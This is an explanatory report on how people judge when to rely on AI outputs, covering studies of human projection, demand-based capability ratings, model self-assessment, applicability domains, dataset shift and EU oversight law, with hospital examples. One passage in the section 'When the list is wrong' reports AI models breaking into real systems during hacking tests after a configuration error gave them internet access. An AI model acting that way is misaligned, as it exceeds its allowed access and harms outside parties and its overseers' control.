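An overseer who judges a system by a single level of ability will find it hard to use the system for only some tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who gave each of 60 mathematics problems to either a random person or an AI. After each choice, they learned whether their pick had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more grade-school problems and ten more high-school problems, for a larger payment.

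People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would average 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all and 10.1 if people did.

Half of the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. The others used an AI presented as a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

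People who expected Morgan to do well on one kind of problem tended to expect it to do well on the other. By the end, people with the black box no longer made this connection, unlike the other group. The black box also lowered people's expectations at the start, but this explains only part of the difference between the two groups' choices.

It is less certain that the black box helps people make the best choice. In an earlier run with 309 people, it also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it didn't increase the share who chose best. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems people find harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the two kinds of problem by school level in the later run.

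People don't expect every ability to go together, though. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux think this is because people see ability in mathematics as closely linked to ability in physics but not literature.

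A more capable model can be more dangerous when its user generalises from one answer to related questions. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon learns this and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems and gives it all three types of problem. If the three types are equally common, the second model gets a third of its problems wrong, while the first gets none wrong.

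To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained software to predict when people would change their minds, then used it to simulate which questions people would choose to ask. When mistakes did little harm, larger models did better on the chosen questions. When mistakes did serious harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a few good answers had made the simulated users too confident. The result depends on how closely the simulation matches people's real choices, which they did not observe.

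### What has aged

Two early findings made the problem widely known. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task. A 2024 study led by Lexin Zhou, who later led the work on general scales, concluded that there was no set of easy tasks that people could count on the language models of the time to get right.

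The findings about particular models are now out of date. Current models would get nearly all of the 414 school problems right, and GPT-4's limits in 2023 don't show what a consultant can safely delegate today. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date. Years of daily use may have taught some people to judge AI better, but sixty rounds of immediate feedback did not stop a third of the Morgan group from giving the AI everything.

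Projection would also lead to different mistakes with a better model. If a model gets 99% of school problems right at every level, someone who trusts it less on harder problems will mostly waste time rechecking correct answers to the hard ones.

Human and machine difficulty still differ, but not always as completely as they did for ChatGPT 3.5. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty for secondary-school students was known, and estimated how hard each one was for OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B from the activity inside its network. The correlation between this estimate and the students' difficulty was about 0.65 when the model reasoned briefly and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length. Human difficulty was still some guide to the model's, but a weaker one when the model reasoned at length, which is also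 when it solved the most problems.

### Whether anyone could work out the answer

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked people and language models to predict the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from studies published after March 2025, so that the results would not be in the models' training data. The human forecasters worked in the relevant subfields, and three-quarters of them had doctorates. Their accuracy was about 20%, while the 15 models ranged from 14% to 26%.

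The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' own ratings were nearly useless as a guide to their accuracy, which stayed around 20% whether they rated a question feasible or not. Their stated confidence was no better. But Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on questions the experts rated feasible.

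This only seems to conflict with the results on school mathematics, because the two studies asked about different things. A school problem contains everything needed to solve it, so its difficulty for people depends on things like how many steps they can keep in mind, which may not limit a computer. The experts in *SciPredict* rated whether known principles and the description of the experiment were enough to determine the result. When that information is not enough, a forecaster can do well only by luck.

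The ward doctor can use the same distinction. Asking whether the model has what it needs to get the answer right is better than asking whether she would find the task hard. The steroid conversion, for example, is tedious for her but may be simple for the model. If she asks whether a patient can safely go home and forgets to mention his transplant, even an excellent model lacks the fact that matters, just as the readmission model did for Patient C.

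The evidence for this is limited. The experts were not trying to predict whether an AI would succeed, so they might do worse at that task. They also can't have given the top rating to more than a fifth of their answers if they were right 20% of the time overall, 80% of the time at the top rating and at least 5% of the time at every other rating. The models did better on multiple-choice questions than on questions with numerical answers, so the experts' ratings may partly reflect the format.

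### Rating the task instead

Another approach replaces the overall impression of difficulty with a separate rating for each thing a task demands. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, rates a question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, defines atypicality by how uncommon the task is and how unlikely it is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks and the internet. ADeLe therefore still considers whether a case is unlike the training data, but as one rating among many.

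GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, following written rules with examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the full set of questions.

A model also gets a score on each scale, equal to the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To measure its knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge, and fit the curve

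chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d))),

where d is the demand, a is the model's ability and k is how sharply success falls as demand rises. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, scored 4.3.

The Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with children, illustrates how a prediction works. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look when she returns, one has to realise that she still believes the marble is in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 on the first scale and 5 on the second, and k is 1. Its chance of success is then about 12%, and being better at reasoning about quantities wouldn't raise it. If its ability to understand other minds rose to 5, the chance would be about 73%.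 But because the test is famous, its atypicality is low, and a model might pass because it has memorised the answer. A version with new characters and objects would be a fairer test.

A model's ability score is the level of demand at which it is wrong half the time. That is much too unreliable for most work on a ward, so the doctor needs the whole curve of success against demand, not just the score. If k is 1, the demand has to be about 4.6 levels below the ability for the model to succeed 99% of the time, so a model with an ability of 5 would be that reliable only on tasks that demand almost nothing. The real curves are steeper on some scales and flatter on others.

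The researchers got their best predictions by training a separate program on all 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They judged it by its AUROC for telling the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The average across the 15 models was 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of training, and 75% on whole collections of tests left out of training. A language model trained on the text of the questions also scored 84% on familiar tasks, but it fell to 79% on new ones and took 300 hours to train, compared with four seconds for the program.

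Microsoft, which took part in the research, says in its summary *ADeLe* that performance on new tasks can be predicted with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The AUROC on new tasks was 85%, which is still good, but AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct.

These results also make human projection look more reliable. Higher ratings on most of the scales went with lower success, so a task's difficulty, as people understand it, does help predict a language model's chances. Projection goes wrong when people rely on one overall impression. A doctor who judges the Portuguese letter hard because she can't read Portuguese is rating it on her own weakest scale, which may be one of the model's strongest.

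### The model's own estimate

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it can do the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by having language models estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model tested was overconfident on average, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could do than for those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models, which showed some improvement.

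A second experiment offered each model nine contracts in sequence. A model earned a dollar for completing a task, lost a dollar for failing, and could turn any contract down. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Because the models overestimated their chances of success, they accepted too many. GPT-4.1 hardly changed after seeing its own failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It did better because it became more cautious, as its estimates still separated the tasks it could do from the others no better than before.

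This suggests that overseers can use such estimates to rank tasks even when the estimates are too high. If a model gives 90% for tasks that it completes 60% of the time, the doctor can still give more scrutiny to the tasks with lower estimates. The hospital would have to check, on its own tasks, how often the model is right at each level of confidence, because *SciPredict* found that the models' confidence in those forecasts carried almost no information about their accuracy.

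Models' estimates of their chances of success don't necessarily improve as they work. Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 500 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten models were clearly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after the first step. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so levels of overconfidence may have changed since.

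Lugoloobi and colleagues used a language model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Activations are numbers that describe the network's internal state, and the researchers recorded them after the model had read the question but before it started its answer. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to make the prediction. On mathematics problems, the AUROC was above 70% for several models. For competition problems, the predictions were a better guide to which ones GPT-OSS-20B would fail than how difficult the problems were for humans.

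The probe worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. On mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B got 86.6% of problems right with little reasoning and 92.0% with a lot, while the probe's AUROC fell from 78% to 64%. A more complex probe reached 76%, which means much of the information was still there but in a form that a weighted sum couldn't pick up. Both probes need access to the model's internals, which a hospital doesn't have if it uses a commercial model over the internet, so only the developer could provide such a warning there.

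### When the topic or the version changes

Suppose the hospital has checked the language model on one kind of question and worked out how much weight its forecasts deserve next to an expert's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, tested whether such weights carry over to other topics. They combined forecasts in the form

combined forecast = b₀ + b₁ × human forecast + b₂ × AI forecast,

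chose the b's that worked best on all topics but one, and applied them to the topic they had left out.

Some of the forecasts concerned the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. For experiments on how the framing of an issue affects opinion, the borrowed weights did almost as well as weights fitted to that topic. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, their average squared error was about six times that of the fitted weights. In another set of forecasts, the borrowed weights did better than fitted weights on questions about closing prices, perhaps because they drew on more data. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the 43 studies were spread over ten topics. But Byun and Wilder found no reliable way to tell in advance on which topics the borrowed weights would do badly.

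Combining forecasts is also less useful when people and models make the same mistakes. On one set of questions about future events, the correlation between GPT-5's errors and those of human experts was 0.96. For the survey experiments, with a smaller model, it was 0.22. Byun and Wilder prove that someone who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is can still be sure of gaining from it if the errors tend to go in opposite directions. If they tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires

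g < c × v,

where g is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, c is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the human's forecast that is noise. Suppose c is 0.4. If half of the variation in a person's forecasts is noise, g has to be below 0.2, but for an expert with only 10% noise it has to be below 0.04. So the better the expert, the harder it is for her to be sure that the AI will help. She also can't treat its agreement with her as much of a second opinion.

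Even on a single topic, the limits change when a new model replaces the old one. On the 16,108 questions that Zhou and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 41% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and o1 got 84%, and OpenAI released all three in under two years. Since o1 missed 16% of the questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 59%, o1 must have been right on at least 73% of the questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong. An overseer who had learned where GPT-3.5 Turbo failed and expected o1 to fail there too would have been mistaken about most of those questions.

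Microsoft notes that newer models generally do better than older ones, but not on every ability scale. Some developers also train small, cheap models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Zhou and colleagues found that such models can reason well for their size but know less than large models. If the hospital's supplier switched to one to save money, it might still convert the steroid dose correctly but fail to recognise a rare disease in the Portuguese letter.

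## Limits of use fixed before deployment

The hospital could spare its doctors some of these judgements by deciding which cases a model may handle before anyone uses it. For the readmission model, the hospital might allow staff in writing to use the labels for patients aged 18 to 90 who are leaving a general medical ward, if the laboratory reports haemoglobin in the usual units and the patient takes no drugs that suppress the immune system. The ward doctor would then check a short list instead of judging for herself whether each patient is too unusual. She would send Patient C to a colleague because he takes such drugs. She would also have to send Patient B, who is 97, until the hospital raised the age limit.

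Someone still has to judge which differences matter. The people who write the list have never met the patient, but they have more time than the doctor, can study the whole record, and decide before seeing a label they might want to keep or reject.

### Chemicals

Chemical regulators have long used such limits. Testing every industrial chemical on animals would be slow and expensive, so companies and regulators also use models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), which its member governments agreed, list five things that should accompany any such model. One is "a defined domain of applicability", because each model simplifies chemistry and gives reliable predictions only for some structures, properties and ways of causing harm.

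OECD (2007) guidance defines a model's applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and effects within which the model predicts with a given reliability. Its example is a simple model that predicts the narcotic effect of an alcohol from its molecular weight, based on data for ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

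When a model uses several variables, a common test is leverage, which measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training set. For a linear regression it is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists the chemical's values with a 1 in front, and X is the table of such lists for the training chemicals. With p variables and n training chemicals, the average leverage in the training set is (p + 1)/n. The usual warning level is three times the average, or 3(p + 1)/n. For 5 variables and 120 chemicals, that is 18/120 = 0.15.

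Leverage is the Mahalanobis distance d on another scale, since h = (1 + d²)/n. In this example, the warning level corresponds to a distance of about 4.1. A chemical at a distance of 3 has a leverage of 10/120, or about 0.08, and passes, while one at a distance of 5 has a leverage of 26/120, or about 0.22, and fails. The factor of three in the warning level is only a convention. One of the OECD's illustrations is a model of toxicity to fish with one variable and 86 training chemicals. Its warning level is 0.07, and six of the training chemicals exceed it.

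A chemical with low leverage can still be outside the domain, because it may contain a harmful arrangement of atoms that none of the training chemicals had. Simple esters, for example, act on fish as mild narcotics, and adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a plain carbon chain doesn't change how a chemical acts on them. But an ester with a halogen next to its carbonyl group is far more toxic, because it reacts with large molecules in the fish's body. If the model's variables don't capture that arrangement, the chemical looks ordinary, just as Patient C does on his six facts. According to the same guidance, the hardest cases to identify in advance are chemicals that the body converts into something more dangerous.

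The width of a model's domain is partly a choice. A narrower domain makes the predictions inside it more reliable but leaves more chemicals without a prediction. The OECD sees no absolute boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions.

Years of practice showed that a valid model with a stated domain can still give unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors examine each prediction separately. They check that the input is correct, that the chemical is inside the domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that it answers the regulator's question. For example, a predicted solubility of 0.09 milligrams per litre with high uncertainty can't show whether the true figure is below a legal threshold of 0.10.

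Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the domain. Many chemicals, though, are near the boundary or can't be placed using the developers' description. For these, assessors check how accurately the model predicted laboratory results for similar chemicals, preferably ones it was not trained on. High accuracy on those chemicals can sometimes justify relying on a prediction for a chemical formally outside the domain, as the 200 follow-ups did for Patient B.

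Deciding which chemicals are similar takes expertise, because two molecules can share most of their structure and differ in the one part that matters. Assessors also have to be careful with a prediction of "no effect", because a model that searches for dangerous fragments will miss any it never learned. The OECD sets no numerical thresholds for these checks, because scientists haven't agreed on any and the right ones depend on what the prediction is for.

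### Roads

Engineers who build automated cars usually describe a system's limits by driving conditions rather than by similarity to training data. The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering association, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions it was designed for. PAS 1883, a 2020 specification from the British standards body BSI, sorts these conditions into scenery (such as the type of road and its junctions), environment (such as rain and darkness), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). The manufacturer then states which conditions in each category the system can handle.

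Some systems enforce their own limits. When Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, it worked only in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h. When those conditions ended, the car gave the driver about ten seconds to take over.

Other manufacturers left the limits to the driver. In March 2019, a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, about ten seconds earlier. Tesla had designed the steering function for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for not paying attention because he relied too much on automation. It also found that Tesla had contributed to the crash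 by not restricting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The board had recommended that manufacturers add such restrictions after a similar crash in Florida in 2016. Tesla argued that operational design domains don't apply to a system of this kind, because the driver must supervise it constantly and decides where to use it.

The limit was easy to recognise, since anyone could see that vehicles crossed the road. Writing it down did not help because nothing made the driver act on it. The car could have used a map to identify the kind of road it was on. Hospital software could likewise withhold a label for a 97-year-old, or ask whether the patient takes immunosuppressants before displaying one. Those checks would work even if the doctor forgot the list, but only for conditions that the software can read or someone can report.

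### Patients who change

A model can stop working even when a hospital respects every limit on its list, because the patients or the hospital have changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021) is a short guide to help doctors recognise this. It groups the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For example, a hospital may adopt a new system of disease codes, start to admit a different mix of patients, or record a diagnosis more often because insurers have begun to pay for it.

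The guide advises doctors to notice when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement, and to ask whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. Someone else usually has to fix the problem, so the guide also calls for a team that can investigate reports from the wards and retrain the model or switch it off.

Their main example is a model that the software company Epic developed and the University of Michigan's hospital used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the hospital switched it off because COVID-19 had changed the patient population and the model was raising false alerts. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had a fever from the virus.

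Wong and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

A nurse with one feverish patient would have struggled to detect this, because the patient's measurements were ordinary, as in the flu example. The total number of alerts was much more informative. After looking at all its patients together, the hospital could simply tell every nurse to stop using the model. An alert rate can also double because twice as many patients really have sepsis, so a hospital that sets a limit on the rate should treat a breach as a reason to investigate.

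### Rules written by users

The people who use a model can also set its limits. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. Users decide in advance which cases the model may handle alone, and deal with the rest in some other way. The researchers tested the idea on a model they had trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors to detect abusive comments.

They recruited 240 people online and asked each to choose at least ten keywords. Three-quarters of them could see the model's predictions while searching comments. For this group, the system reported a comment when it contained a chosen word and the model classified it as abusive. The others had no model, so the system reported every comment containing a chosen word, as many volunteer moderators' tools do. Half of each group worked with Wikipedia comments and half with comments from Reddit, a discussion site that the model had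 not been trained on. The researchers measured precision, the share of reported comments that were abusive.

On Wikipedia, the model alone was more precise than the plain keyword rules, and combining it with people's keywords was better still. The model could use words that would be useless as keyword rules, such as "you", because it could usually detect whether the word was part of an insult.

On Reddit, the model was much worse. Even among comments that it gave at least a 93% chance of being abusive, only 58% were. People's keywords again made it more precise, but no better than plain keyword rules without a model. Some participants had also seen a list of the words the model relied on most, and their full sets of rules did worse than the plain ones. The list may have led them to choose common swear words, which often appear in harmless Reddit comments.

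These participants had found places where an unfamiliar model did better than its average, which is the purpose of a written limit. But they would have done as well without it. They didn't seem to realise this, since those who worked on Reddit were about as confident in their rules as those who worked on Wikipedia.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because abuse takes different forms on the two sites and some slurs are almost perfect indicators of abuse on Reddit. The participants were not moderators, wrote only about ten rules each, and never saw how accurate the model was. Moderators with a year of checked decisions might write better rules, but they should still compare the result with what they could do without the model.

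### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse (quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). A manufacturer can foresee misuse such as driving with Autopilot on a road with cross traffic.

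Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the company that provides a system must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. These requirements all apply as far as is appropriate.

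The last of these gives the ward doctor the power to set aside Patient C's label, but Article 14 contains no test for when she should. It relies on overseers who understand the system's limitations to recognise cases beyond them, although the experiments on young defendants and odd apartments give reason to doubt that people do this reliably. A specific list of limits from the provider would make the duty much easier to meet.

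These rules don't apply yet. Many were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review counts medical devices among these products, so a readmission model that qualifies as a medical device would have until August 2028.

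The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk systems had appeared, and the rest were still in development. Companies that follow such standards can presume they comply with the law.

Even a provider willing to disclose its product's limits may not know them. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build recruitment software on another company's language model. Such a company is responsible for the finished system but may lack the technical information to show that the system complies. The recruiter overseeing the system then has even less information.

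### When the list is wrong

The main objection to written limits is that people can list only what they have thought of. The readmission list might omit transplants because nobody considered them, in which case Patient C would pass every check. That result might then discourage the doctor from opening the patient's notes, just as an endorsement from software might.

A condition on the list can also stop holding, or never have held, without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests of its AI models' hacking skills. The models had been told that the tests were simulations, but a configuration error gave them internet access, and they broke into real systems. Somebody had foreseen the relevant limit, since the tests depended on being cut off from the outside world, but nobody updated the description of the tests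 when it was no longer true.

A fairly good remedy for this second problem is to attach a check to each condition. If the readmission list requires haemoglobin in certain units, the software can compare this week's average with last month's and stop if it has jumped tenfold. If the list assumes the hospital has no transplant unit, somebody should be responsible for telling the model's owners when one opens. A hospital can also give the list an expiry date, so the model stops working unless someone has confirmed each condition still holds.

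The first problem is harder. The hospital can add a condition after each surprise, but that is too late for the first patient, and doctors will stop reading a list of 200 exceptions. It can also end the list with an open question, such as whether anything about this patient would change what the six facts usually mean. Answering that requires some of the judgement the list was supposed to save, but the doctor would have only one question to think about, since the list would already cover the age limits, the units and the known exceptions.

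So a list is most useful for conditions that are known, very important and easy to check. Passing it is only weak evidence that a patient is ordinary.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a doubtful case comes from a list or from the doctor's own suspicion, someone has to decide whether to defer it. Let m be the chance that the model is wrong about a case like this one, r the chance that the human reviewer is wrong, E the cost of an error, and R the cost of a review. Accepting the model's output has an expected cost of m × E. A review costs R, plus r × E for the errors that the reviewer makes. The overseer should therefore defer when

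(m − r) × E > R.

Suppose the hospital rates the harm to patients from an error at 800 and the staff time for a review at 100, on the same scale. If the reviewer is never wrong, a review is worthwhile when the model's chance of error is above 100/800, or 12.5%. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 17.5%.

Suppose Patients A, B and C are at the larger hospital with the intensive-care model, whose record gives the error estimates in the table. A review there has an expected cost of 100 if the reviewer makes no errors and 140 if the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time.

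| Patient | Estimated model error | Expected cost of accepting | Faultless reviewer | Reviewer wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 64 | Accept | Accept |
| B | 10% | 80 | Accept | Accept |
| C, from the five transplant patients alone | 40% | 320 | Defer | Defer |
| C, giving the general record the weight of 20 patients | 14% | 115 | Defer | Accept |

Patient A is an easy case. Patient B's case is less certain, because the record for patients over 90 is also compatible with an error rate of 20%, which would be high enough to defer her case. Based on the best estimate, the doctor should accept the output, and the hospital should check more patients of that age.

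For Patient C, the answer can depend on how much weight the general record gets. The doctor has a medical reason to think the model does worse with transplant patients, so she should give the general record less weight than it has in the last row. If it counts as only five patients, the estimate is 24%, and she should defer with either reviewer.

The doctor should also use the reviewer's error rate for patients like this one. A colleague who is wrong about 5% of ordinary patients might be wrong about 30% of transplant patients. Even if the model is wrong about 40% of them, his review would save only (0.40 − 0.30) × 800 = 80, which is less than it costs, so the doctor should ask a transplant physician to review the case instead.

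The readmission model is wrong for 20% of patients like A. With the same costs as before, a reviewer who is wrong 18% of the time would save 0.02 × 800 = 16 per patient, but each review would cost 100, so the doctor should accept the model's labels. If a reviewer were wrong only 5% of the time, the hospital should review every one of these patients and would hardly need the model. However, readmission is so hard to predict that no reviewer is likely to be that good.

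The rule treats all errors as equally serious, although a missed emergency is usually worse than a false alarm. A hospital can correct for this by using a different E for each label. A "low risk" label then needs a lower chance of error than a "high risk" one before the doctor can accept it.

A hospital can do most of these calculations in advance and put the results on its list, for example by requiring a review for anyone with a recent transplant. The doctor then doesn't have to calculate anything at the bedside, but somebody still has to find the transplant in the notes. If nobody does, the rule will use the 8% error rate for Patient C and accept the model's output.
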